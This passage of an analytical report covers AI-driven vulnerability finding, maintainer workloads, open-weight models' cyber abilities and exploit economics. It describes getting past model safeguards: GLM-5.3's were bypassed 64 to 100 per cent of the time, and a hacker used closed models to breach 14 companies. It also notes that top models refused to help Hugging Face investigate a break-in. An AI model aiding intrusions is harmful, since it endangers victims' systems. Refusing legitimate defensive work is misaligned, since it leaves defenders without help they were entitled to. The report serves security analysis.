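| Duplicates of other Anthropic findings | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Remainder, probably not yet reported | 189 |

The "fixed" label seems to apply only to findings whose details are already public. In an earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) sorted the 202 entries then marked fixed into 113 projects, which he could do only if the ledger named the project for each. The other 412 fixes would then be real repairs that Anthropic hasn't yet made public, partly because it waits 45 days after a fix before publishing the details.

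The waiting period doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Anthropic already knew of 421 fixes on 26 August, and a 45-day wait from then would have ended on 10 October. Most of those fixes should have been public by November, but the ledger had 217. Garrity complains that Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk, and he seems to be right. By searching advisories and kernel changes by hand, he has traced 442 published CVE records to Anthropic's findings. A project normally publishes a CVE record when it has a fix to offer, so 217 is too low.

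Garrity's doubt about the rising share of valid findings also has some basis. Even if the firms had confirmed all 1,368 findings they reviewed after August, the share would have reached only 93.2 per cent, but it reached 94.2. Anthropic must therefore have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some rejected findings from the count, and the dashboard doesn't show which.

The two sides also differ over how serious the flaws are. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude graded 91.5 per cent critical or high, while maintainers gave those grades to 51.3 per cent. The outside firms had agreed with Claude's grade 89 per cent of the time in Anthropic's sample. A firm sees a memory error and what an attacker could do with it, while a maintainer also knows whether any real program calls the affected function in a way that triggers the error. Maintainers also have a reason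 to grade low, since a lower grade means less urgent work. Stenberg says he intends to turn down more reports about problems that hurt no actual user.

### Duplicates and rediscovery

Garrity warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to its findings, the more of them other people would find and fix first. When the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, he took the increase as proof of this in the VulnCheck post. Anthropic, however, counts an entry as a duplicate if it turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. EconoTimes adds that the two earlier entries were labeled "merged", so part of the increase may be a change of labels.

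In October Anthropic said that maintainers who wanted bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The November dashboard shows 3,225 reports sent without outside review, and adding back the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879. If that match is more than a coincidence, about a third of the reports those maintainers received repeated other Anthropic findings, and sorting out the repeats was part of the work they accepted by agreeing to skip the review.

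The evidence of rediscovery by outsiders is thinner:

- Garrity found 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.
- An earlier VulnCheck post, from June, describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found, and supplied a fix for, well before Anthropic's report.
- When testers went through 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanning service, 11 were real but repeated either a known issue or another finding.
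- The 419 withdrawn entries include some that repeated a known issue, along with findings that Anthropic retracted or re-entered after an edit.

If the 18 came from a pool of roughly the 202 fixed entries, about 9 per cent of Anthropic's findings had been fixed before they were reported. If the typical wait was three months, that is about 31 per cent a year, higher than most of the rates from before AI search. The true rate could easily be half that, because flaws that are already fixed are more likely to become public quickly and so are overrepresented in the pool. Some of the 18 patches may also have been routine cleanup by developers who didn't know there was a vulnerability.

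The overlap between two independent searches can in principle show how many flaws a program has left. If the searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *o* in common, the program has about *a* × *b* / *o* findable flaws in total. When each search finds 100, an overlap of 50 implies a total of 200, and an overlap of five implies 2,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The formula gives too low a total because some flaws are easier to find than others, and both searches tend to catch the easy ones. It doesn't work on Anthropic's duplicates, because a single scan may hit the same bug through several different crashes. It would work if vendors published how many of each month's reports repeated flaws that their own searches had already found.

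### curl's year

Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl received three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers handled them, and someone usually replied within an hour. Several people then spent hours to days working out whether the claim was true. Most reports didn't describe a security problem, and only a small fraction were valid.

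Many of the bad reports that year were made up, and they were a burden because volunteers had little time. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so one convincing fake can use up all the time a volunteer has that week.

The reports that replaced the fakes in 2026 are mostly accurate, but they take longer to deal with because someone has to understand each one and decide whether any real program could hit the problem. Stenberg still estimates hours to days of work per report. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

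By October 2026 reports were arriving at about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, one of his weekly letters. That was an unusually bad week, but it was some 20 times the rate of the year before. Suppose Stenberg gave 40 hours a week to reports and six colleagues gave three hours each. The team would have 58 hours for 70 reports, or 50 minutes per report. With the previous year's three or four a week, the same people would have had more than 16 hours for each. (This assumes that Stenberg does nothing else, which isn't so, since he also makes the releases.)

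The team seems to have kept confirming about one in nine reports. Between 16 and 24 October, about 70 reports came in, and the number of confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a fix to ship rose from five to thirteen. That increase of eight is 11 per cent of the 70 reports, the same share as in the batch that Anthropic's scanner sent in November. The estimate is loose because some of the eight may have come from older reports and the team hadn't finished with the newest.

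Maintainers still have to release fixes for the flaws they confirm. curl's 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, describes also preparing new versions of three older releases that some users stay on, which took another 55 patches. He mentions that Daniel Gustafsson had left the security team.

The curl team responded by handling reports below high severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, puts their share over the last few years at more than 90 per cent. Under the process described in Stenberg (2026), *Scrutinize our assessments*, a maintainer labels each suspected vulnerability as awaiting assessment, anyone may comment, and the team then marks it as a vulnerability of a given severity or as an ordinary bug. An outsider with a good argument can have the decision reopened. Stenberg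 doesn't expect the work per report to shrink, but he hopes that more people will share it, and that the AI users who look for gaps in curl's fixes after each release will now do so before the release.

AI-assisted fixes have also created a backlog for maintainers, who have to review a stranger's patch much as they would a bug report, even if it took little effort to produce. Contributors have been sending curl many more changes written at least partly by AI, often with long generated explanations, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. Since October, curl has limited each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

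It is hard to tell whether curl is running out of flaws. The October record came after a year in which AISLE, Anthropic and many others had searched the code, and five more confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting two days after the release. New findings tend to be less serious, according to Stenberg's slides, and the scanner rated 44 of its 45 November findings as low severity. Many recent reports depend on odd combinations of options that no application uses. This pattern would fit if searchers had found nearly all the serious flaws and were left with an almost endless supply of trivial ones. But the high-severity flaw fixed in October, only the third since 2021, turned up after most of that year's searching.

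curl's load is heavier than most projects', but the direction is common. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some now get hundreds at a time. Many senders can't answer follow-up questions, because an AI agent found the problem and may have sent the report as well.

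### Ninety-nine reports out of thousands

In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Microsoft already used the system of the same name on its own products. Its Windows security team runs it on the deepest parts of the operating system, and Microsoft feeds the validated findings into the alert system its developers already use.

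Microsoft and GitHub's pilot covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, six projects that get money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. A Microsoft security model scanned the projects first, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then reproduced the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted a maintainer. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says this took about two days per project.

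By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in a released version. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, the raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read, if "thousands" means only 2,000, while the 99 reports would have taken at most 99 hours. The researchers spent between one and seven hours per report, depending on whether "two days" means one person's time or that of all seven.

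Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small service that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities and checks each finding before reporting it. Cornelißen says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the findings.

| | Reports | Projects | Checked before reporting | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source reports | 5,087 | 680 | 1,862 | 12% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 6 | All | 56% |
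| KIberschutz | 120 | 15 | All | 80% |

Checking reports before sending them looks much better here, but the table exaggerates its effect. GitHub picked six projects that it already funds and whose maintainers had agreed to take part. Both smaller efforts come from people with an interest in showing that their method works. Anthropic's definition of a fix also varies. The dashboard counts only fixes that the maintainers have released, while the glossary requires only that "a patch has landed". By the stricter definition the pilot's share is 14 per cent, close to Anthropic's 12, although the pilot's maintainers had much less time. A better test would compare the 1,862 reports that outside firms checked with the 3,225 that went out unchecked, but the dashboard gives one total for both.

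A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depends on how much time the maintainers have. The pilot is consistent with that, since 44 of the 99 reports were still open even though they had arrived checked and with a proposed fix.

### Who does the checking

On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on OSS-Fuzz that uses Claude instead of fuzzers to scan enrolled open-source projects at intervals. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff had managed to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The scanner skips this review and emails Claude's reports directly to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, concludes that this solves Anthropic's problem, but that whether it solves the maintainers' problem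 depends on how much time they have.

Anthropic's free scanning service does offer open-source projects some protection. They can tell the scanner which inputs to distrust and how to grade severity, and they can pause the reports or leave (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). In the early test, 85 of the 97 serious findings met Anthropic's standard for a formal report, and only one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as people's and sometimes better. An attached exploit lets an engineer confirm the flaw at once.

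curl accepted five of its 45. The two results are less contradictory than they look. The test covered only findings of high and critical severity, and curl's were nearly all low. Professional testers judged the first set, while curl's own maintainers, who had just raised their bar, judged the second. Even they wavered. VulnCheck reported on 9 November that curl had confirmed six low-severity flaws among the first 34, so at least one verdict must have changed by the time Stenberg counted five for the whole batch. The scanner had also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, which the team had not started on by mid-November.

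According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the scanning service suits projects "already able to keep up with verified high/critical vulnerability reports", and it accepts only established ones that matter to many users. curl enrolled within about two weeks of saying that its maintainers were overloaded. Stenberg explained on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. If so, getting them all at once from one sender, with test cases and often a suggested patch, saves work. Projects too small or too short of help to qualify get neither the scan nor the reports, although attackers can still scan their code.

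Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports a tool called Scrutineer that makes whoever runs the search responsible for checking the findings. The tool first uses a project's published security policy to record what the project promises its users, so that it can drop findings about behaviour the project never promised to prevent. Then it lists every place in the code where hostile input could do damage and keeps only those that such input can reach. Serious findings get a second, independent check. A person has to approve each finding at every stage, and the maintainers hear about it only after someone has confirmed it.

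Scrutineer also covers some of the slow steps after discovery. It drafts the smallest patch that would work, and produces none if it can't tell an attack from legitimate use. It estimates whether the patch would break the packages that rely most heavily on the project, since the risk of breakage was the most common reason for delay in the OpenSSF survey. After the maintainers accept a fix, it watches for the release that contains it. The people running it are mostly security engineers for the services that distribute open-source packages and teams that Alpha-Omega funds. They have to approve each report, so it can send only as many as they have time for.

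Funding has come mostly as computing credits. In August Anthropic put $35 million of Claude credits into what SecurityWeek calls the Defender Advantage Fund. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) says the fund is for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. GitHub's fund, which also pays for training, has added $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. GitHub is also working on its reporting tools to cut the number of poor reports that reach maintainers.

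TNW points out that credits help projects that already have someone to use them. Paid as wages at $100 an hour, $35 million would buy 350,000 hours, or about 78 hours for every Anthropic report that still lacks a known fix. This slightly overstates what wages could buy, since credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. Experienced people would also have to be available to hire. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will all stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg thinks a new team with the right skills is unlikely to appear by then, and says curl may have to drop support for the library that summer.

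## What cheaper discovery has given attackers

Attackers can use the same kind of AI models as Anthropic and Mozilla, either by getting past the restrictions on a commercial model or by waiting for an open-weight model to match it, which has taken about half a year. It is harder to establish what attackers have done with these models, because public records cover only the attacks that somebody noticed.

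### How soon attackers can have the same model

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured how far open-weight models lag behind *closed* models, which people can use only through their developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

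AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities at the start of the year, so by this measure anyone could download a comparable model by the summer.

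The models also attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

| What AISI ran | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
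| Same | Same | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The savings are probably smaller than they look. The tasks that both models always solved were presumably the easy ones, and V4-Pro, for its $1.19, made less progress through the network than an older, second-tier Claude model. The prices for the open-weight models are also estimates, because AISI didn't run those models through their developers.

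The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defends it, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the attacker, and its designers made sure an attack could succeed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks skill or just persistence. But AISI didn't tune the open-weight models for hacking, and an attacker might.

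AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The next open-weight model to appear, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the network once in ten attempts. If its runs cost as much as GLM-5.2's, each completed attack cost about $460, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at the lowest wage that Pesoli and colleagues assume.

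Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the weights have been public since 28 August and that running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes. An ordinary desktop computer can't run it, but a criminal group could rent a machine that can.

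GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes every gain to further training and says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected (*GLM-5.3*). It reports that the model's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security research firm Irregular set the model 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

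Estimates differ on how far behind this leaves open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) for Anthropic, says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, which would make the lag less than five months. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is better at exploits, where Z.ai says it improved most, than at other hacking tasks. The longer estimate seems safer, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of a rival model that anyone can download.

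Some attackers use closed models despite their safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes how a single hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged ten violations of their usage policies. Uren points out that nobody can tell legitimate security testing from crime without knowing who is asking and why. GLM-5.3's safeguards are weaker still. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the leading American models had declined to help.

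Restricting Mythos Preview to selected defenders gave them a head start of perhaps five to seven months. That is long enough to fix one flaw, since even the kernel's slow repairs take about 100 days from report to installation, but it was too short to fix all the flaws that had been found. Two days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, outside firms had judged 4,576 of Anthropic's findings to be real, and Anthropic knew of 421 fixes.

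### What a flaw is worth to each side

Most estimates of what attackers earn from a flaw are guesses, like the $200 per break-in for the dentists' booking system. *Smart contracts*, which are programs that run on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), are an exception. Many of them hold cryptocurrency, so a flaw in one is worth whatever a thief could take out. Researchers can copy the blockchain, let an AI agent attack the copy and count the simulated takings.

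In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a project for Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, used GPT-5 to search 2,849 smart contracts that had no known flaws. Running the model once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 a contract. It found two flaws, together worth $3,694, so each cost an average of $1,738 to find and brought an average profit of $109.

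The scan was profitable only because the agent found both flaws. One was worth about $2,500, and without the other the scan would have lost nearly $1,000. The profit figure also leaves out the cost of building the agent. But in June, when more money was available to take, the larger flaw alone would have yielded nearly $19,000. Xiao and colleagues found that how much an attack earned depended mainly on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on how complicated the attack was.

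Other people also found both flaws. An attacker used the smaller one four days after the agent discovered it and took about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer was first to reach the money exposed by the larger one and returned it to its owners. Two flaws are a small sample, but people seem to rediscover flaws quickly when the code is public and the reward is cash.

Costs were also falling quickly. The amount of text a model needed to process for each successful exploit fell by about two thirds across four generations of Claude, in under six months. If GPT-5's costs had fallen as much, the scan's profit would have been about $2,500 instead of $218.

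Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculated how much a flaw has to be worth before searching pays. Their agent, A1, worked on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed in the past, using six different models. It produced working exploits for 26 of them, and the 432 attempts cost $335 in total. The model for profit per contract is the attacker's entry condition with the chance of success spelled out:

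expected profit = *ρ* × *P* × *S* × *R* − *C*

Here *ρ* is the share of contracts with a flaw, *P* the chance of finishing before somebody else attacks, *S* the chance that the agent can build the exploit, *R* the money the exploit yields and *C* the cost of analysing one contract. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, Gervais and Zhou find that an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth $6,000 and a defender when it is worth $60,000. That share is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, or 0.07 per cent.

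An attacker who has to scan a thousand contracts to find each flaw and breaks even at $6,000 is spending about $6 a contract, and a defender using the same agent spends the same. The defenders in this study report flaws for bug bounties or step in to pause a contract. A bounty of a tenth of the money at risk would produce exactly this tenfold gap between the break-even points. If so, the gap reflects how much each side is paid, not any advantage that AI gives attackers. An owner who stood to lose the whole $6,000 would break even at the same point as the attacker, while a volunteer with no money at risk and no bounty would never break even.

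Delay also lowers a defender's chance of finishing in time, from about 87 per cent when it starts at once to about 39 per cent after a week. The study's abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89 per cent to 6–21 per cent, but only the second range includes the chance that the model finds the exploit at all. Dividing that chance out gives the 39 per cent figure. These figures come from 19 past thefts, and in half of them the flaw had been publicly visible for more than 24 days before anyone used it.

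Agents have been better at attacking contracts than at fixing them. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), the best model at repair produced passing patches for 21.3 per cent of cases and 11.1 per cent of hard ones, while the top models' exploit scores stayed above 25 per cent on hard cases. One model's patches blocked 98.9 per cent of attacks but passed only 1.1 per cent of the time, because they also broke the contract for ordinary users. Spending more didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 per cent on exploits at 37 cents a case, and Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 per cent at $4.45.

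**Smart contracts show the effect of cheaper discovery clearly because they lack most of the obstacles to profiting from attacks on ordinary software.** The code and the balance are both public. An attacker can test an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and see exactly what it will do on the real one, so checking a candidate takes almost no effort. The thief takes the money directly, without having to find victims, stay hidden inside a network or sell stolen data. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) points out that the loss is often instant and irreversible, so the owner can't recover the money by stopping the attack sooner.

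Flaws in ordinary software have no such price. *BountyBench* (2025), which tested agents on 40 real bounties, had to estimate the value of finding and patching a flaw from what companies had paid, and it gave exploits no separate value. The smart-contract results show that a search can pay for itself without a person choosing the targets, but they are little help in estimating what an attacker would earn from a flaw in a mail server, where finding the flaw is only the first step.

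### Which flaws attackers have used

The best public counts of real attacks come from VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities alongside CISA's. *State of Exploitation 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts 884 flaws for which evidence of an attack first appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29 per cent of them on or before the day the CVE record was published, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) adds 495 flaws for the first half of 2026, when the share fell back to 23.4 per cent. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) breaks both sets down by the time between the publication of the CVE record and the first evidence of an attack.

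| Time since publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, or not yet published | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The half-year total is about 12 per cent above half of the 2025 figure. The first row shrank slightly, from 128 per half-year to 116, though it would probably have grown if AI had given many attackers a supply of secret flaws. The second row nearly doubled, from 40 to 75. Attackers seem to be getting faster at using flaws that others have just published.

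Garrity also reports that the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. The median fell because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old when first attacked. The share attacked within a month of publication barely changed, at 38 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026.

The first row can include flaws that already had a public fix, so it isn't an exact count of zero-days. Copy Fail's fix had been public for three weeks when the flaw got its CVE record, and an attack in those weeks would have fallen in that row. CVE records also come out faster for some products than for others, and a change in that delay would move flaws between rows even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

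Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of new CVE records rose by 45 per cent, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10 per cent. Since late 2023, the ratio of exploited flaws to published ones has fallen from 2.7 per cent to 1.4 per cent. So there is no sign yet that attackers have used most of the extra flaws.

Rapid7 (2026), a security company that investigates break-ins, reports more alarming figures. It counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The two companies count different flaws and rely on different evidence, and both sell protection. The number of published exploits is a worse guide to attacks than either company's count. VulnCheck found that AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work, accounted for much of the 16.5 per cent rise in exploit coverage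 in 2025.

### Few attacks on flaws that AI found

By November 2026, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 per cent. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. In July he had found evidence of attacks on 14 of a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws.

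Two attacks among Anthropic's 442 flaws is about what one would expect for flaws this new. Only 126 of them had been published by late July, so most had been public for less than four months. In the first half of 2026 about 35,000 CVE records came out, and attackers used roughly 200 of those flaws within a month, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, one would expect attacks on two or three of Anthropic's flaws. The general ratio of 1.4 per cent would give about six, but it also counts attacks on old flaws. Anthropic's flaws therefore seem about as attractive to attackers as any others.

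The comparison also can't show how useful AI is to attackers. A flaw gets onto the list of those credited to AI because a defender found and reported it, usually with a fix on the way. If the defender's search worked as intended, attackers should have had little chance to use the flaw. A flaw that a criminal found with GLM-5.3 wouldn't be credited to AI. When evidence of its use came out, it would appear on VulnCheck's list like any other, and nobody would know how the criminal had found it.

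### What the counts miss

Counts include only the attacks that someone has noticed, and a careful spy who uses an exploit against a few people may go undetected for years. Garrity warns that evidence often surfaces long after publication, so the 2026 figures will rise as investigators re-examine old break-ins. Good evidence of what attackers did with the models of spring 2026 may not appear until 2027 or later.

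The number of flaws known to be exploited depends on who is recording attacks. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real machines with known flaws, and these recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in its data. CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those 61. The number of exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data rose sharply from 2024. Garrity attributes this to companies that protect WordPress websites, which had begun assigning CVE numbers on a large scale. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report 70 of the 495. Some of the apparent growth in attacks on websites therefore came from more people recording them.

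The counts also leave out most attacks on the small programs that cheaper exploits should endanger most. A flaw in one firm's own payroll program, for example, will almost never get a CVE number, so an attack on it won't raise these totals. The totals don't measure the number of victims either, because a flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

By mid-2026, cheaper searching had probably not led to a large rise in mass attacks through new flaws in widely used products, because security companies watch those products closely and would have seen it.

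### Cheaper ways in

Attackers may have had little reason to search for new flaws. The hacker who broke into 14 companies mostly gave vague instructions to an AI, which looked for exposed services and possible vulnerabilities in them and then collected the data. Uren thinks an open-weight model small enough to run locally could now do the same work. Uren also describes intruders who got into the business software company Klue with an old login that still worked, then took data from at least five security firms that were its customers. FortiBleed, a large campaign that began against Fortinet network equipment in February 2026, started with scanning the internet and guessing passwords.

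Old flaws are also cheap to use, since somebody has already found them and often published an exploit. In the first half of 2026, 30 per cent of the flaws on VulnCheck's list were more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared. Many of the break-ins that Rapid7 (2026) investigates still begin with a known weakness that the victim had not dealt with. Many machines stay unpatched for months, so a criminal who will accept any victim can usually find one without a new exploit. An attacker who wants to get into one particular iPhone can't rely on old flaws, which is why brokers still charge millions for new exploits.

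Even so, the balance appears to be moving towards vulnerabilities. Verizon now ranks them as the most common way into an organisation. In the second quarter of 2026, 62 per cent of the exploited flaws that Rapid7 (2026) tracked needed no user action, such as clicking a link, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Such flaws suit attackers who want to automate everything. The more sophisticated criminals also use new flaws. VulnCheck says that 56.4 per cent of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs exploited were first discovered through zero-day attacks.

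AI also lowers the cost of attack methods that don't need new exploits, such as scanning for exposed machines and writing convincing emails. A fall in the price of new exploits therefore won't necessarily make them a larger share of attacks. For an ordinary company, the first effect of cheap AI may be more break-ins by these familiar methods.

### From a published fix to an exploit

The sharpest growth in the VulnCheck data was in flaws that had been public for a month or less. An attacker can start from the published fix for these flaws. Turning a fix into an exploit that works on real machines used to take weeks of work by scarce experts.

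AI models can now do much of it. ExploitBench measures almost exactly this step, using 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, got complete control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 got it in none. A month later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which scored far above Kimi K3's overall 32 per cent on the same benchmark. This suggests that attackers with no access to the best closed models can now automate part of this step.

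Copy Fail shows how faster exploit development affects users who are waiting for an update. Its fix was public for 28 days before Theori published the flaw, and in the RAND data the median time to develop an exploit for a known flaw was 22 days. An attacker who noticed the fix at once and worked at that pace would have had about six days to use the exploit before the flaw was published. If a model could develop the exploit in one day, the attacker would have had 27 days, even with the maintainers working just as quickly.

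Speeding up this step also weakens the *embargo*, the period in coordinated disclosure when a vulnerability is kept private. In an open-source project, a fix, a new test or a discussion can hint that something is wrong. These clues used to be safe enough in practice because few people had the time and skill to follow them up. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn them into working exploits, so embargoes protect users less and projects need to write and release fixes faster (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)).

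An embargo still helps if the fix stays private until users can install it. Linux kernel fixes become public before distributors have picked them up, so Openwall's request for a week's notice would help only if the kernel's developers also kept the fix private for that week.

Doing that for every flaw would mean more private work for people who are already short of time, and in October curl did the opposite and began handling most of its reports in public. Public handling is probably the right choice for minor flaws, since few attackers would bother with them. For a serious flaw in a project whose fixes pass through many distributors, shortening the wait between the public fix and the update may help most, because an attacker with a good model now gains most during that wait.

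## A worked model of exposure as costs fall

Cheaper searching helps defenders and attackers find a flaw sooner, but someone still has to install the fix. A small model can roughly estimate the average exposure window for one flaw in a released program.

### Two searches for one flaw

Friendly finders, such as maintainers, bounty hunters and AI companies, discover the flaw at a rate of *d* per year. If *d* is 0.5, they take two years on average. Attackers search independently and discover it at a rate of *a* per year. Both rates stay constant, so a search that has failed for a year is no closer to success than a new one. Users install the fix after a repair delay of *L* years, counted from the friendly discovery.

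The defenders find the flaw at time *F* and the attackers find it at time *A*. The fix arrives at *F* + *L*, so the window lasts *F* + *L* − *A* if the attackers find the flaw before the fix arrives, and zero if they don't.

On average *F* is 1/*d* and *A* is 1/*a*, so *F* + *L* − *A* averages 1/*d* + *L* − 1/*a*. That is too low, because a flaw that attackers find after the fix counts as a negative window when it should count as zero. The correction depends on how often this happens and how late the attackers are. Friendly finders come first with probability *d* / (*a* + *d*), and the attackers then miss the flaw for the whole repair delay with probability e<sup>−*aL*</sup>. In those cases the attackers would still need another 1/*a* years on average. Multiplying the three quantities and adding the result gives the expected window:

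*W* = 1/*d* + *L* − 1/*a* + *d* × e<sup>−*aL*</sup> / (*a*(*a* + *d*))

If the fix were instant (*L* = 0), this would simplify to *a* / (*d*(*a* + *d*)). That is the chance that attackers find the vulnerability first, *a* / (*a* + *d*), times the 1/*d* years that friendly finders then take to find it too.

### Where cheaper searching stops helping

If search costs fall *k*-fold and neither side changes its spending, *d* and *a* both increase *k*-fold. Böhme and Falk's experiments support this proportional increase for fuzzing, but nobody has measured it for AI.

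With an instant fix, a tenfold fall in cost would always cut the window tenfold. The repair delay changes this. Suppose *a* is much smaller than *d*, and attackers rarely find the flaw before the fix arrives. If the flaw lives for *T* years, attackers find it with a probability of about *aT*, at a random moment, so the window then averages *T*/2. The expected window is *aT*²/2. Averaging over the possible values of *T*, and multiplying both rates by *k*, gives

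*W* ≈ (*a*/*d*) × (1/(*kd*) + *L* + *kdL*²/2)

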